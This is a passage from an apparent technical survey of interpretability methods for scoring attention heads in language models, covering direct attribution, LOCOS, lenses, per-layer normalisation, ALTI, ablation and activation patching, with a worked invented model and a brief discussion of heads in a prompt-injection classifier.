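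An example with illustrative numbers from Gema and colleagues shows how much the comparison matters. A 12-token needle sits in a 3,000-token text, and the answer is "Yuki". The head gives 0.08 of its attention to the word "Kiasma" in the needle, and that position adds 1.3 to the answer's logit. All 12 needle tokens add 4.7, and the other 2,988 positions add 58.3. Plain direct attribution would give the head a score of 63, with more than nine tenths of it from outside the needle. After rescaling, the outside positions count for 0.23, and the head's score is about 4.5.

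LOCOS leaves out the final normalisation. Gema and colleagues argue that, in the models they tested, the normalisation does little more than rescale at each step. That is right for $\rho$, which all heads share at a given step, but $\gamma$ weights each coordinate differently, so omitting it could change the heads' ranking.

Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS against a detector that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. The older detector looks for literal copying. It gives a head credit when the head's strongest attention falls on a token inside the needle and that token matches the one the model generates. The top head scored 0.97 by this rule on a standard needle test, but the top score on NoLiMa was 0.03. They show mathematically that the two methods agree on heads that copy literally, when attention is concentrated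 on one token and different tokens have nearly orthogonal unembedding rows.

For the main comparison, the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing each head's query, which normally varies with the input, with a constant average. They then scored the model's answers on 800 new trials using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the correct answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

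| How the 50 disabled heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Older detector, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Older detector, scored on the standard needle test | 0.292 |
| Needle comparison with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402, no matter how many were disabled. Disabling just the top five LOCOS heads lowered it to 0.321. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score to nearly zero in five of the study's six models and to about 0.1 in the sixth.

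The row for attention weights only is a control that keeps the needle comparison but replaces $\phi_{t,j}$ with $\alpha_{t,j}$. On Qwen3-8B, this control closes about half the gap between the better version of the older detector and LOCOS, so a good part of the improvement comes from comparing positions rather than from projecting onto the answer. The projection also helped on Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346) and Gemma-3-12B, but LOCOS and the control did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

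On Gemma-3-27B the order reversed. Disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, while disabling 20 LOCOS heads lowered it only to 0.369. In that model, where a head reads was a better guide to its importance than what it writes directly toward the answer. Gema and colleagues therefore claim that LOCOS is more reliable across models, not that it has a larger effect in every one.

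### Is the ablation test circular?

LOCOS selects heads because they raise the answer's logit, so disabling them should lower that logit almost by definition, whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues tried to answer this objection by disabling the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as making a large contribution to the answer that comes mostly from outside the needle. If only the size of the contribution mattered, disabling these heads should also hurt performance. But disabling up to 50 of them left ROUGE-L near its normal value, about the same as disabling random heads. The researchers conclude that the source of a contribution matters.

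The control is weaker than it looks, because a head can get a negative score in two ways. It may raise the answer's logit using the rest of the text, or lower it using the needle. Gema and colleagues note the second possibility in their mathematical appendix. We would not expect disabling a head that lowers the correct answer's logit to hurt task performance, so finding little harm would not be evidence for or against circularity.

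The rescaling makes the second kind of head more likely to reach the bottom of the list. In the example with 3,000 tokens, a head that ignores the needle has to add 249 logits from the rest of the text to score −1, while a head that reads the needle has to subtract only 1 logit. All of the bottom 50 heads had negative scores in every model, but either kind of head can have a negative score. A cleaner control would rank heads by their positive contribution from outside the needle and disable the highest-ranked ones.

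Tests on other tasks are better evidence. Disabling the LOCOS heads left accuracy on simple arithmetic and questions about well-known facts near normal, so the damage was not general. Disabling the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B also lowered accuracy on two long-text benchmarks not used to choose them. It fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires following objects as characters move them around. Selecting heads that raise the logits of NoLiMa answers does not guarantee either drop. On MuSiQue, however, LOCOS lost its advantage over the older detector in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, where disabling the older detector's heads did more damage.

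### Late layers and the two lenses

Direct attribution tends to favour late layers. A head near the end of the model has few components after it, so most of its effect has to be direct. A head in an early layer can have a large effect through later heads and MLPs and still score zero, as head B does. In Qwen3-8B, the top ten groups of heads found by LOCOS (groups that share keys and values) were in layers 29 to 34 of 36. This could mean that retrieval happens late, or only that the method is best at detecting heads in late layers.

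Two older tools help to separate these explanations. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. In the invented model, the lens gives the answer a logit of 0 after layer 1, 3 after layer 2 and 1.8 after layer 3. If we ignore normalisation, the change in the answer's logit across a layer is the sum of that layer's direct contributions, so the logit lens misses the same effects as direct attribution.

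The tuned lens, by Nora Belrose and others, corrects for part of what later layers do. For each layer l it learns a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$, trained so that applying the unembedding to $A_l x + b_l$ comes as close as possible to the model's final predictions. A head's corrected score is then

$$u_y \cdot A_l\, o_t^{(l,h)}$$

If the invented model's attention weights are the same on every input, we can work out its ideal lens. Head C adds y to x, and head D then removes 40 per cent of x, so the final x is 0.6(x + y), where x and y are the values after layer 1. The corrected score of B is therefore 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The final x is also 0.6 times the value of x after layer 2, so C gets 1.8 too. A still gets 0 and D still gets −1.2. B now gets credit, but the scores add up to 2.4 rather than 1.8, because B and C both get credit for the same contribution.

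A lens of this kind is linear, so it can't capture what an MLP does with a head's output. Oskin objects to trained lenses in general because each one is a second model that researchers also have to understand.

When Gema and colleagues applied a tuned lens to Gemma-3-27B, the high scores remained in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had ranked too low to notice also appeared among them. The correction only partly explained why attention alone had done better on this model. It closed much of the gap when many heads were disabled, but disabling only its top-ranked heads did less damage than disabling those ranked highest by plain LOCOS.

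They also compared LOCOS with activation patching, which lets all later components respond. For each head in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they copied its activation from a run with the needle into a run with the needle missing or scrambled, and measured how much the answer's logit recovered relative to its strongest rival's. Patching's top ten heads were also mostly in the upper layers, so the late concentration does not seem to be just a product of the direct score. However, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Two random lists drawn from hundreds of heads would usually share none, so the methods agree to some extent, but too little for one list to replace the other.

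Some of the disagreement was in layer 0 of Gemma-3-12B, where heads scored high under LOCOS but not under patching. LOCOS may overrate these heads because later components cancel what they write, or patching may underrate them because it tests one head at a time and other heads can do the same job. Gema and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and they advise reading the 50 heads on the LOCOS list as a set that matters together, rather than assuming each head matters on its own.

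### A zero score with an effect, and a high score without one

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) found both kinds of error. They studied mathematical solutions in which a model writes a single wrong plus or minus sign and then calculates correctly from there. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B misplaced one minus and gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83. They replayed each solution up to the sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the logit of the other sign. They then computed how much each head in the last 13 layers directly contributed to the lead, and switched off selected heads to see how much the lead changed.

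In Gemma-3-27B, even the top-ranked heads had direct contributions of about zero, with the top head at −0.01 logits on 70 errors in integration by parts, a calculus method. Yet switching off that head, head 4 in layer 60, raised the wrong sign's lead by 1.36, and switching off head 5 in the same layer lowered it by 1.01. On 73 new errors, the effects went in the same directions but were less than half as large, at +0.51 and −0.45. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the effects to the MLPs after the heads. If they are right, a head can act indirectly even two layers from the end of a 62-layer model, so the direct score can miss most of a late head's effect.

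Phi-4 had the opposite problem. Head 33 in layer 36 contributed 2.89 logits directly to the wrong sign on determinants and 3.99 on integration by parts, more than any MLP layer in that model. Switching it off lowered the lead by only 0.46 and 0.23, and even these small effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. The direct contribution may still have been real, since later components can make up for a missing head, but it overestimated the effect of removing the head by several logits.

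A profile of heads also leaves out the MLPs, which may account for most of a decision. In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, the strongest head contributed about a seventh to a half as much to the wrong sign as the strongest MLP layer. Colouring the heads by their scores would make the top head in such a model look important, but the colours would compare it only with other heads.

### What a negative contribution means

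The negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name in particular. Oskin's measurements suggest that a negative score in a profile often does not reflect an effect specific to the correct answer.

Oskin split each head into channels (the entries of its value vector) and each MLP into units, and computed each one's direct contribution to the predicted token. Across 18 models, the negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net total. At that ratio, if the net contribution is 10 logits, the positive contributions add 80 and the negative ones subtract 70. In a model that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, the ratio was twenty.

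With such heavy cancellation, the number of components a prediction seems to depend on changes with whether their signs are counted. In the GPT-2-style model, the 53 largest positive contributions add up to 90 per cent of the net total. If signs are ignored, reaching 90 per cent of the total takes 23,971 components, about half of all those in the model. The figures for whole heads would be less extreme, because positive and negative channels within a head cancel when they are summed into the head's score.

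To find out whether the negative contributions target particular tokens, Oskin collected a hundred pairs of positions in each model tested. The two positions in a pair had the same last four tokens but led to different confident predictions because of something earlier in the text. Oskin found no components pushing specifically against the losing token, although they should have appeared if the model chose by suppressing the alternative. The total push against the losing token was no different from the push against any other token. Its net contribution was positive in at least 95 per cent of pairs, and it lost because the winner's was larger, by a median of three to five logits.

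Removing components led to the same conclusion. When Oskin removed eight components that promoted the winner, the prediction changed in 30 to 72 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight that pushed against the loser made the loser win in only 8 to 26 per cent of pairs, and Oskin says the same would happen for any token. Most of the negative total therefore looks like a by-product of how the model carries and organises information in the residual stream.

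This does not rule out heads like 10.7 and 11.10. Oskin removed eight channels or units at a time, whereas a GPT-2 head has 64 channels, and few ordinary sentences contain two competing names as the IOI prompts do. The IOI score is also a difference between two names' logits, so a downward push shared by both names cancels out. A negative score on a single logit could be part of the general push against all tokens, but a negative score on the difference means that the head raises the other name's logit relative to the answer's.

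Even when their signs are right, the scores overstate how much removing components lowers the answer's logit. In Oskin's GPT-2-style model, the logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of the removed components' summed contributions, because removing them changed what the remaining components computed.

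## Can heads in different layers be compared on one scale?

For many measures, a score of 3 in layer 1 does not mean the same as a score of 3 in layer 40, because the residual stream changes length as it passes through the model and because early heads have more components after them. Readers often compare heads across all layers, for example by picking out the ten highest scores, but this doesn't work for such measures. Researchers can rescale the scores to correct for depth, but rescaling can also remove real differences between layers.

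### How depth affects a score

When a component adds a vector o to a stream h, the squared length of the stream becomes

$$\|h + o\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|o\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot o$$

Adding o makes the stream longer unless o points far enough against it. A hundred updates of length 1 produce a stream of length 10 if they are all perpendicular, and 100 if they all point the same way. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), growth can be close to the same-direction case early in training, when the layers' outputs point in roughly the same direction as the embedding. Streams in the paper's standard models grew up to 120 times as long as in its proposed alternative.

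The blog post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially* measured the growth in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The stream's norm grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer from layer 5, reaching nearly five times its initial size by layer 41. The post tentatively suggests that this happens because layers read a normalised copy of the stream, so a layer can outweigh an old vector with a slightly larger new one more easily than it can cancel the old one exactly. However, the first token follows a different curve, and in some other models the stream shrinks in the last two layers.

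In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the residual stream is nearly five times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5. If a head in each layer writes a vector 2 per cent as long as the stream it adds to, the later head's raw output norm is therefore nearly five times the earlier head's.

One correction is to divide each output's length by the length of the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports this ratio for whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Layers with a low ratio could still matter. When the researchers skipped one layer at a time, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it affected the model's output predictions about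 as much as skipping an early layer.

The same head output can also count for more or less depending on which component reads it. Suppose every reader in the invented model divided the stream by its length, with the head outputs unchanged. Head B's output of 3 would be scaled to 1.00 for layer 2, 0.71 for layer 3 (because C lengthened the stream), and 0.86 for the unembedding (because D then shortened it).

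The problem is worse in models that normalise the stream itself rather than a copy. The original transformer does this after every addition, as *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes:

$$x_{l+1} = \text{LN}(x_l + F_l(x_l))$$

Here LN is the normalisation and $F_l$ is an attention block or an MLP. Each step rescales everything earlier components added to the stream. Suppose twelve later updates are each perpendicular to the stream and as long as it is, and LN restores the stream's length each time. An early output then shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at each step, to 1/64 of its original length.

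Even direct logit attribution, which measures every head in the same unit, depends on a normalisation scale recorded during the run. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared these scores in GPT-2 small with the true direct effects, which are calculated with the scale allowed to change, and found an average error of about 50 per cent across all heads. The two are exactly equal in a version of the model without normalisation.

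Finally, a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 132 heads and 12 MLPs after it, whereas a head in the last layer has only one MLP after it. Rescaling a head's output cannot show how much it affects those later components.

### Four scales for the same scores

Let $s^{(l,h)}$ be the raw score of head h in layer l. The usual choices are as follows.

| Scale | Formula | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
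| Raw score | $s^{(l,h)}$ | Nothing, so effects of depth remain |
| Share within the layer | $s^{(l,h)} / \sum_{h'} s^{(l,h')}$ | Differences in size between layers |
| Share of the whole model | $s^{(l,h)} / \sum_{l',h'} s^{(l',h')}$ | Differences in total size between inputs |
| Per-layer L2 normalisation | $s^{(l,h)} / \sqrt{\sum_{h'} (s^{(l,h')})^2}$ | Differences in size between layers |

Dividing each head's score by the total across all heads in the model leaves their ranking on a single input unchanged, so it doesn't correct for depth. It mainly helps when averaging over inputs, because it stops inputs with large scores from dominating. It works badly when scores can be negative, because the total can then be close to zero. L2 normalisation avoids this problem by dividing by the square root of the sum of squared scores, which keeps each score's sign.

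Applied to the output norms in the invented model, the four scales give the following values.

| Head | Raw norm | Share within layer | Share of model | L2 within layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 3% | 1.2% | 0.03 |
| B | 3 | 97% | 41.2% | 1.00 |
| C | 3 | 100% | 41.2% | 1 |
| D | 1.2 | 100% | 16.5% | 1 |

D's share of its layer is slightly larger than B's share of its own, although D's output is less than half as long as B's. Similarly, in a real layer where all the heads write very little, the one that writes slightly more than the others can get a high score.

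The best evidence for normalising by layer comes from older work on image recognition. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to remove the least useful feature maps (the outputs of individual image filters) from a network called VGG-16. They measured the true effect on the loss of removing each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn, then compared the resulting ranking with one from a gradient-based estimate that takes less computation. Within layers, the estimate had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with the true effects. Across the whole network, the correlation was 0.14 with raw scores and 0.73 after per-layer L2 normalisation. The estimate ranked feature maps well within each layer, but its scale differed between layers.

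Normalisation did not help every score. It lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.44 when Molchanov and colleagues ranked the feature maps of another network, AlexNet, by the size of their weights. Per-layer normalisation also hides real differences in importance between layers. In VGG-16, for example, the median feature map tended to matter less in deeper layers.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) uses the same L2 normalisation for gradient-based scores of attention heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also got the best overall results when they normalised by layer in their search for inactive heads. Dividing by the layer average is therefore a sensible default for finding heads that write little, but it can't show which layers matter.

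### Closeness to the sum

Another way to compare heads across layers is to measure all of them against the same vector. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced a method called ALTI, which scores each part of a sum by how close it is to the total. If the parts $z_1, z_2, \dots$ add up to r, the share of part i is

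$$c_i = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_i, r)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, r)}, \qquad \text{proximity}(z_i, r) = \max\left(\|r\|_1 - \|z_i - r\|_1,\; 0\right)$$

The L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues designed ALTI to measure how much each input token contributes to a layer's output, and they gave two reasons for preferring it to the length of each part. Length doesn't account for direction, so a long vector that points away from the total still scores high. The ordinary norm also squares each coordinate, so a few unusually large coordinates can dominate the result.

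In the invented model, the final stream is (1.8, 3, 0.09), with an L1 norm of 4.89. The embedding is zero, so only the four heads contribute to the stream.

| Head | L1 distance from the final stream | Proximity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.80 | 0.09 | 2.4% |
| B | 1.89 | 3 | 81.3% |
| C | 4.29 | 0.6 | 16.3% |
| D | 6.09 | 0 | 0% |

D moves x in the negative direction while the final x is positive, so D's output is further from the final stream than the zero vector is. Its proximity is 4.89 − 6.09 = −1.2, which the formula clips to 0. Without the clipping, B's share would be 120 per cent and D's −48 per cent, which could not be read as shares of a whole. But the clipping also gives D the same score as a head that writes nothing, even though D removes 40 per cent of the answer's logit.

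C also loses credit because of D. C wrote 3 to x, but the final value is 1.8, and ALTI subtracts the excess of 1.2 from the 1.8 that remains. If D's attention weight were 0.25 instead of 0.2, D would remove half of what C wrote and C's share would drop to zero, even though the answer's logit would be 1.5 and C would be its only positive source.

ALTI does not detect that C uses B's output, even though B's high share looks like an improvement on direct attribution, which gave B nothing. If we deleted C, the final stream would be (0, 3, 0.09) and B's share would rise to 97 per cent, although the answer's logit would be zero.

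The shares also depend on which state of the stream serves as the total. C's share is 49 per cent instead of 16 when the total is the stream just after layer 2 and the incoming stream counts as another part. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) used this layer-by-layer version for attention heads. It traced a prediction back through the model and kept only connections whose share exceeded a threshold.

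On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Ferrando and Voita's method recovered most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, along with several heads outside the published circuit that were active on almost every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when they subtracted the results for similar prompts with three different names, so the heads' function was probably general rather than specific to the task. In Llama 2-7B, on 1,000 ordinary web sentences, heads passed the threshold more often in lower layers than in higher ones.

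Ferrando and Voita also point out that MLPs usually score higher than heads partly because their method counts each MLP as one part but splits attention into many. A component's share can therefore change when the researcher divides the sum differently, even though the model stays the same.

### A score that adds direction

ALTI can't tell whether a head supports a particular answer. In September 2026, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) proposed an influence score that multiplies ALTI-style shares by the head's projection onto the logits:

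$$S^{(l,h)} = \Delta^{(l,h)} \cdot C^{(l,h)} \cdot w^{(l)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the projection onto the difference between two logits, C is the head's share within its layer, and w is the layer's weight, scaled so that all layers' weights sum to 1. Only $\Delta$ determines the score's sign. Unlike direct contributions, the scores of all heads do not add up to the logit difference, because the shares and weights form a weighted average.

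Bouger and colleagues applied the score to a 12-layer DeBERTa model trained to label prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are inputs that try to make a language model ignore its instructions or safeguards. The test set had about 30,000 prompts, roughly two thirds of them benign. For each of four outcomes (injections caught, injections missed, benign prompts passed and false alarms), they listed the three heads with the strongest average push towards each label.

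Heads in the last two layers took 20 of the 24 places on these lists, heads in the first layer took the other four, and heads in the nine layers in between took none. Head 6 in the last layer had the strongest average push towards "injection" for all four outcomes, peaking at 0.13 on false alarms. It also had the strongest push towards "benign" on two of the lists. Each average covers only inputs where the score had the relevant sign, and averaging over all inputs would have hidden much of this.

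The concentration in late layers is the reverse of the pattern that Ferrando and Voita found in Llama 2, even though both studies used the proximity formula. The models and tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but projecting intermediate outputs onto the final logits probably explains at least some of the difference, because it favours late heads. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that this projection is their method's main limitation. They also leave normalisation out of their equations, arguing that it affects all contributions to an example in a similar way. This is hard to accept for DeBERTa, which normalises the residual stream after each addition, so the output of a first-layer head is rescaled many more times than that of a last-layer head.

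### Does the product find more important heads?

To test the score, Bouger and colleagues removed the six top heads for injections caught and, separately, the six top heads for benign prompts passed. They chose the heads in three ways: by the full score, by the projection alone and by the share alone. The table shows how far F1 fell. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of injections caught with the proportion of alarms that are correct. A negative number in the last column means the model passed more benign prompts after the removal.

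| Heads chosen for | Criterion | Loss of F1 | Injections no longer caught | Benign prompts no longer passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections caught | Full score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Injections caught | Projection alone | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Injections caught | Share alone | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Benign prompts passed | Full score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Benign prompts passed | Projection alone | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
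| Benign prompts passed | Share alone | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

Bouger and colleagues conclude that combining the criteria leads to the largest loss of performance, but this is true only for the first group. In the second, the projection alone led to a larger loss than the full score, and the full score's loss was no larger than the share's. Averaged over the two groups, the loss was 0.012 for the projection alone and 0.0115 for the full score.

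The second group has another problem. Its heads were supposed to support the "benign" decision, but removing the six chosen by the full score changed only nine of about 20,400 correct benign decisions, and it made the model miss 138 more injections. The score had identified heads that had some effect on the classifier, but not the one their selection implied.

The study also reports no control with randomly chosen heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues included one in their tests, and it matters more here because all the losses are small. Without it, we can't tell whether removing any six heads would have lowered F1 by about 0.01. The remaining heads may compensate for the missing ones, as Bouger and colleagues suggest, or the heads selected by the score may matter little.

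Multiplying the three factors may also be unhelpful because the product counts the size of a head's output more than once. Doubling the output doubles the head's projection and usually raises its share. If any factor is zero, the product is zero whatever the other two are.

Both effects of a zero factor appear in the invented model. To calculate the layer weights, we can apply ALTI to the stream after each layer, which gives 0.67 for layer 1, 0.33 for layer 2 and 0 for layer 3. Head C then scores 3 × 1 × 0.33 = 0.99. Head D has a projection of −1.2 but scores zero, because ALTI clips the contribution of its layer. (In a real model with hundreds of coordinates, a head can lower one logit and still be close to the stream overall, which is why Bouger and colleagues do find negative scores.)

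The answer depends on head B, which has 97 per cent of the most heavily weighted layer. But its projection is zero, so its score is 0 × 0.97 × 0.67 = 0.

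## What changes when a head is removed?

Ablation detects head B's contribution, which direct attribution and the influence score missed. Because later layers respond to the head's replaced output, ablation measures the head's total effect, including what passes through later heads and MLPs. The result depends on the replacement value and on which other heads are still working.

### Four replacement values

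The researcher first runs the model on an input x and records a measure f(x), such as the answer's logit. In a second run on the same input, the program overwrites the output of head h in layer l with a vector a, and the later layers continue from the altered stream. The score is the fall in the measure:

$$\Delta^{(l,h)} = f(x) - f\left(x;\; o^{(l,h)} \leftarrow a\right)$$

A full profile needs one such run for every head.

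| Method | Replacement a | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The zero vector | What happens if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a reference set | What does the head add that is specific to this input? |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on a random other input | What happens if the head carries information about another input? |
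| Activation patching | The head's output on a chosen, matched input | Does the head carry the difference between these two inputs? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation from mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. The difference matters for a head that adds nearly the same vector on every input. Later layers were trained with that vector present, so zero ablation can seriously harm the model's performance even though the head conveys almost nothing about the input.

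*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used mean ablation for this reason on a first layer whose heads all had direct scores near zero. Mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper concluded that the heads' outputs hardly depend on their inputs. The test can't show whether the model needs the heads' average output, because mean ablation keeps it.

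Zero ablation is the harsher of the two. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both when cutting models down to the parts one task needs. Zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

A researcher can also limit how later heads respond to the removal. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a variant that records all attention weights in a normal run, then sets one head's output to zero in a second run that reuses those weights. Later heads can still read different values, but they can't change where they attend. This variant would miss most of the effect of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, because those heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend.

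### How the replacement creates an effect

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a head's output can hurt a model. Deletion removes information the head carried about the input. Spoofing adds false information, which makes later components treat the input as a different one or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. An ablation score combines both effects, but only the deletion part measures what the head contributed.

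Head B's score can change greatly with the choice of replacement, even though its role in the model stays the same. After B, the invented model's logit is 0.6 times the value in y. Suppose B writes 3 to y on the current text, −3 on one reference text and 7 on another, so the reference average is 2. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 1.8, and mean ablation lowers it by 0.6. Resampling from the first reference text lowers it by 3.6, making it negative, while resampling from the second raises it by 2.4.

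To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task, which they call optimal ablation. Any constant removes all information about the input, so they attribute any extra damage from zeros, means or resampled values to spoofing. For the median component on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 per cent of that from zero ablation, 33 per cent of that from mean ablation and 18 per cent of that from resampling. On their account, most of the loss that the usual methods measure on this task comes from the replacement values.

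Li and Janson evaluate optimal ablation by measuring how far the ablated model's predictions depart from the original model's, so a head that was making the answers worse also gets a positive loss. Their measure would not distinguish head D from a helpful head with an effect of similar size.

### Activation patching between matched prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend replacing activations with values from a carefully chosen second prompt in most situations. Suppose we want to know how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The procedure has four steps:

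1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the first prompt, overwriting one head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for the other heads.

The choice of second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt reveals components that handle the landmark. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would reveal components that track the language, and a pair of prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of" would reveal those that select which fact to recall. A component that produces the same output on both prompts gets a score of zero, no matter how much the model's output depends on it.

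The direction of copying also matters. In noising, the researcher copies a head's activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary. In denoising, the researcher copies the activation from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one and checks whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether the clean activation is sufficient.

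Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that noising and denoising can give different results. If a behaviour needs two parallel heads to both be right, noising either head breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still wrong. If either head is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising one has no effect.

In the invented model, the logit is 0 on a corrupted prompt where the token that B reads yields nothing. Copying the clean output of either B or C into this run brings the logit back to 1.8, and noising either head in the clean run lowers it from 1.8 to 0. B and C get identical scores under both tests, although B supplies the information and C only passes it on. Path patching can distinguish them by letting the change reach only one later component. Sending B's clean output only to C restores the full 1.8, while sending it directly to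 the unembedding leaves the logit at 0.

The choice of output measure can change a profile too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. They prefer the difference between two logits, but this can also mislead, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly. A patch that only damages the model can therefore reduce the wrong answer's lead and look like a partial repair.

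### Estimating every head's effect at once

Michel and colleagues wanted a score that did not need a separate run for each head. They multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 when the head is off, and measured how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to the mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left| o_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial o_h(x)}\right|$$

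The expectation $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over inputs. We can compute the derivative for every head with one forward and one backward pass. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it, inputs where a head helps would cancel out inputs where it hurts. But this also means we can't tell from the score whether a head helps more than it hurts.

With masks, the invented model's logit is $3\,\xi_B\,\xi_C\,(1 - 0.4\,\xi_D)$. If the logit replaces the loss, heads A to D score 0, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.2. These scores equal the sizes of the removal effects because the logit is linear in each mask when the others are fixed.

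### Removing one head and removing many

In 2019, Michel and colleagues applied their masks to a translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer and a BERT model with 144 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both models are small by current standards. They first removed heads one at a time. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder changed the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) by a statistically significant amount when removed, and four of those eight removals raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points from a score of 36.05.

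They then kept only the best head in one layer at a time. This did little harm for most layers, and it didn't significantly lower BERT's accuracy for any layer. But the translation model lost 13.56 points when its last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder was reduced to one head.

Finally, they removed heads from the whole network in order of $I_h$, lowest first. They could remove about 20 per cent of the heads in the translation model and 40 per cent of those in BERT without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Ranking the heads by $I_h$ worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone.

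Over 90 per cent of the encoder's heads appeared dispensable when removed one at a time, but each was dispensable only while the rest of the model remained. A head may look redundant because another head would perform its function if it were removed. Once that other head is gone, the first is no longer redundant. In the invented model, the effects of single removals fail to add up for a different reason.

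| Removed | Logit that remains | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 1.8 |
| D | 3 | −1.2 |
| C and D | 0 | 1.8 |

Removing head C alone lowers the logit by 1.8, and removing head D alone raises it by 1.2, so the separate effects add up to a fall of 0.6. Removing both heads lowers the logit by 1.8, because D only reduces what C has written and removing it has no effect once C is gone.

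### When a gradient stops matching ablation

Attribution patching extends the gradient shortcut to any replacement. If the replacement differs from the normal output by $\delta$, the estimated change is the gradient of the output measure multiplied by $\delta$. The estimate assumes that the measure keeps changing at its initial rate from the normal output to the replacement. This assumption works well for small changes and for nearly linear parts of the network, such as residual addition.

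The gradient estimate of a patch's effect fails when a softmax is saturated, meaning that one token already has almost all the attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and the first leads by 5 in attention score, which gives it a weight of 0.993. A small change in the score hardly affects the weight, so the gradient is only 0.0066. If a patch lowers the first token's score by 10, the gradient predicts that its weight will fall by 0.07, but it actually falls by 0.99, to almost zero.

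*AtP* (2024) found many such missed effects, especially for queries and keys. To catch them, it recomputes the attention weights exactly after a query or key changes and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. The gradient can also miss the effect of raising a low weight. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 5 for a weight of 0.007.

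Exact treatment of one softmax doesn't solve the whole problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from how the later network responds. They expand the true effect one step further than the gradient:
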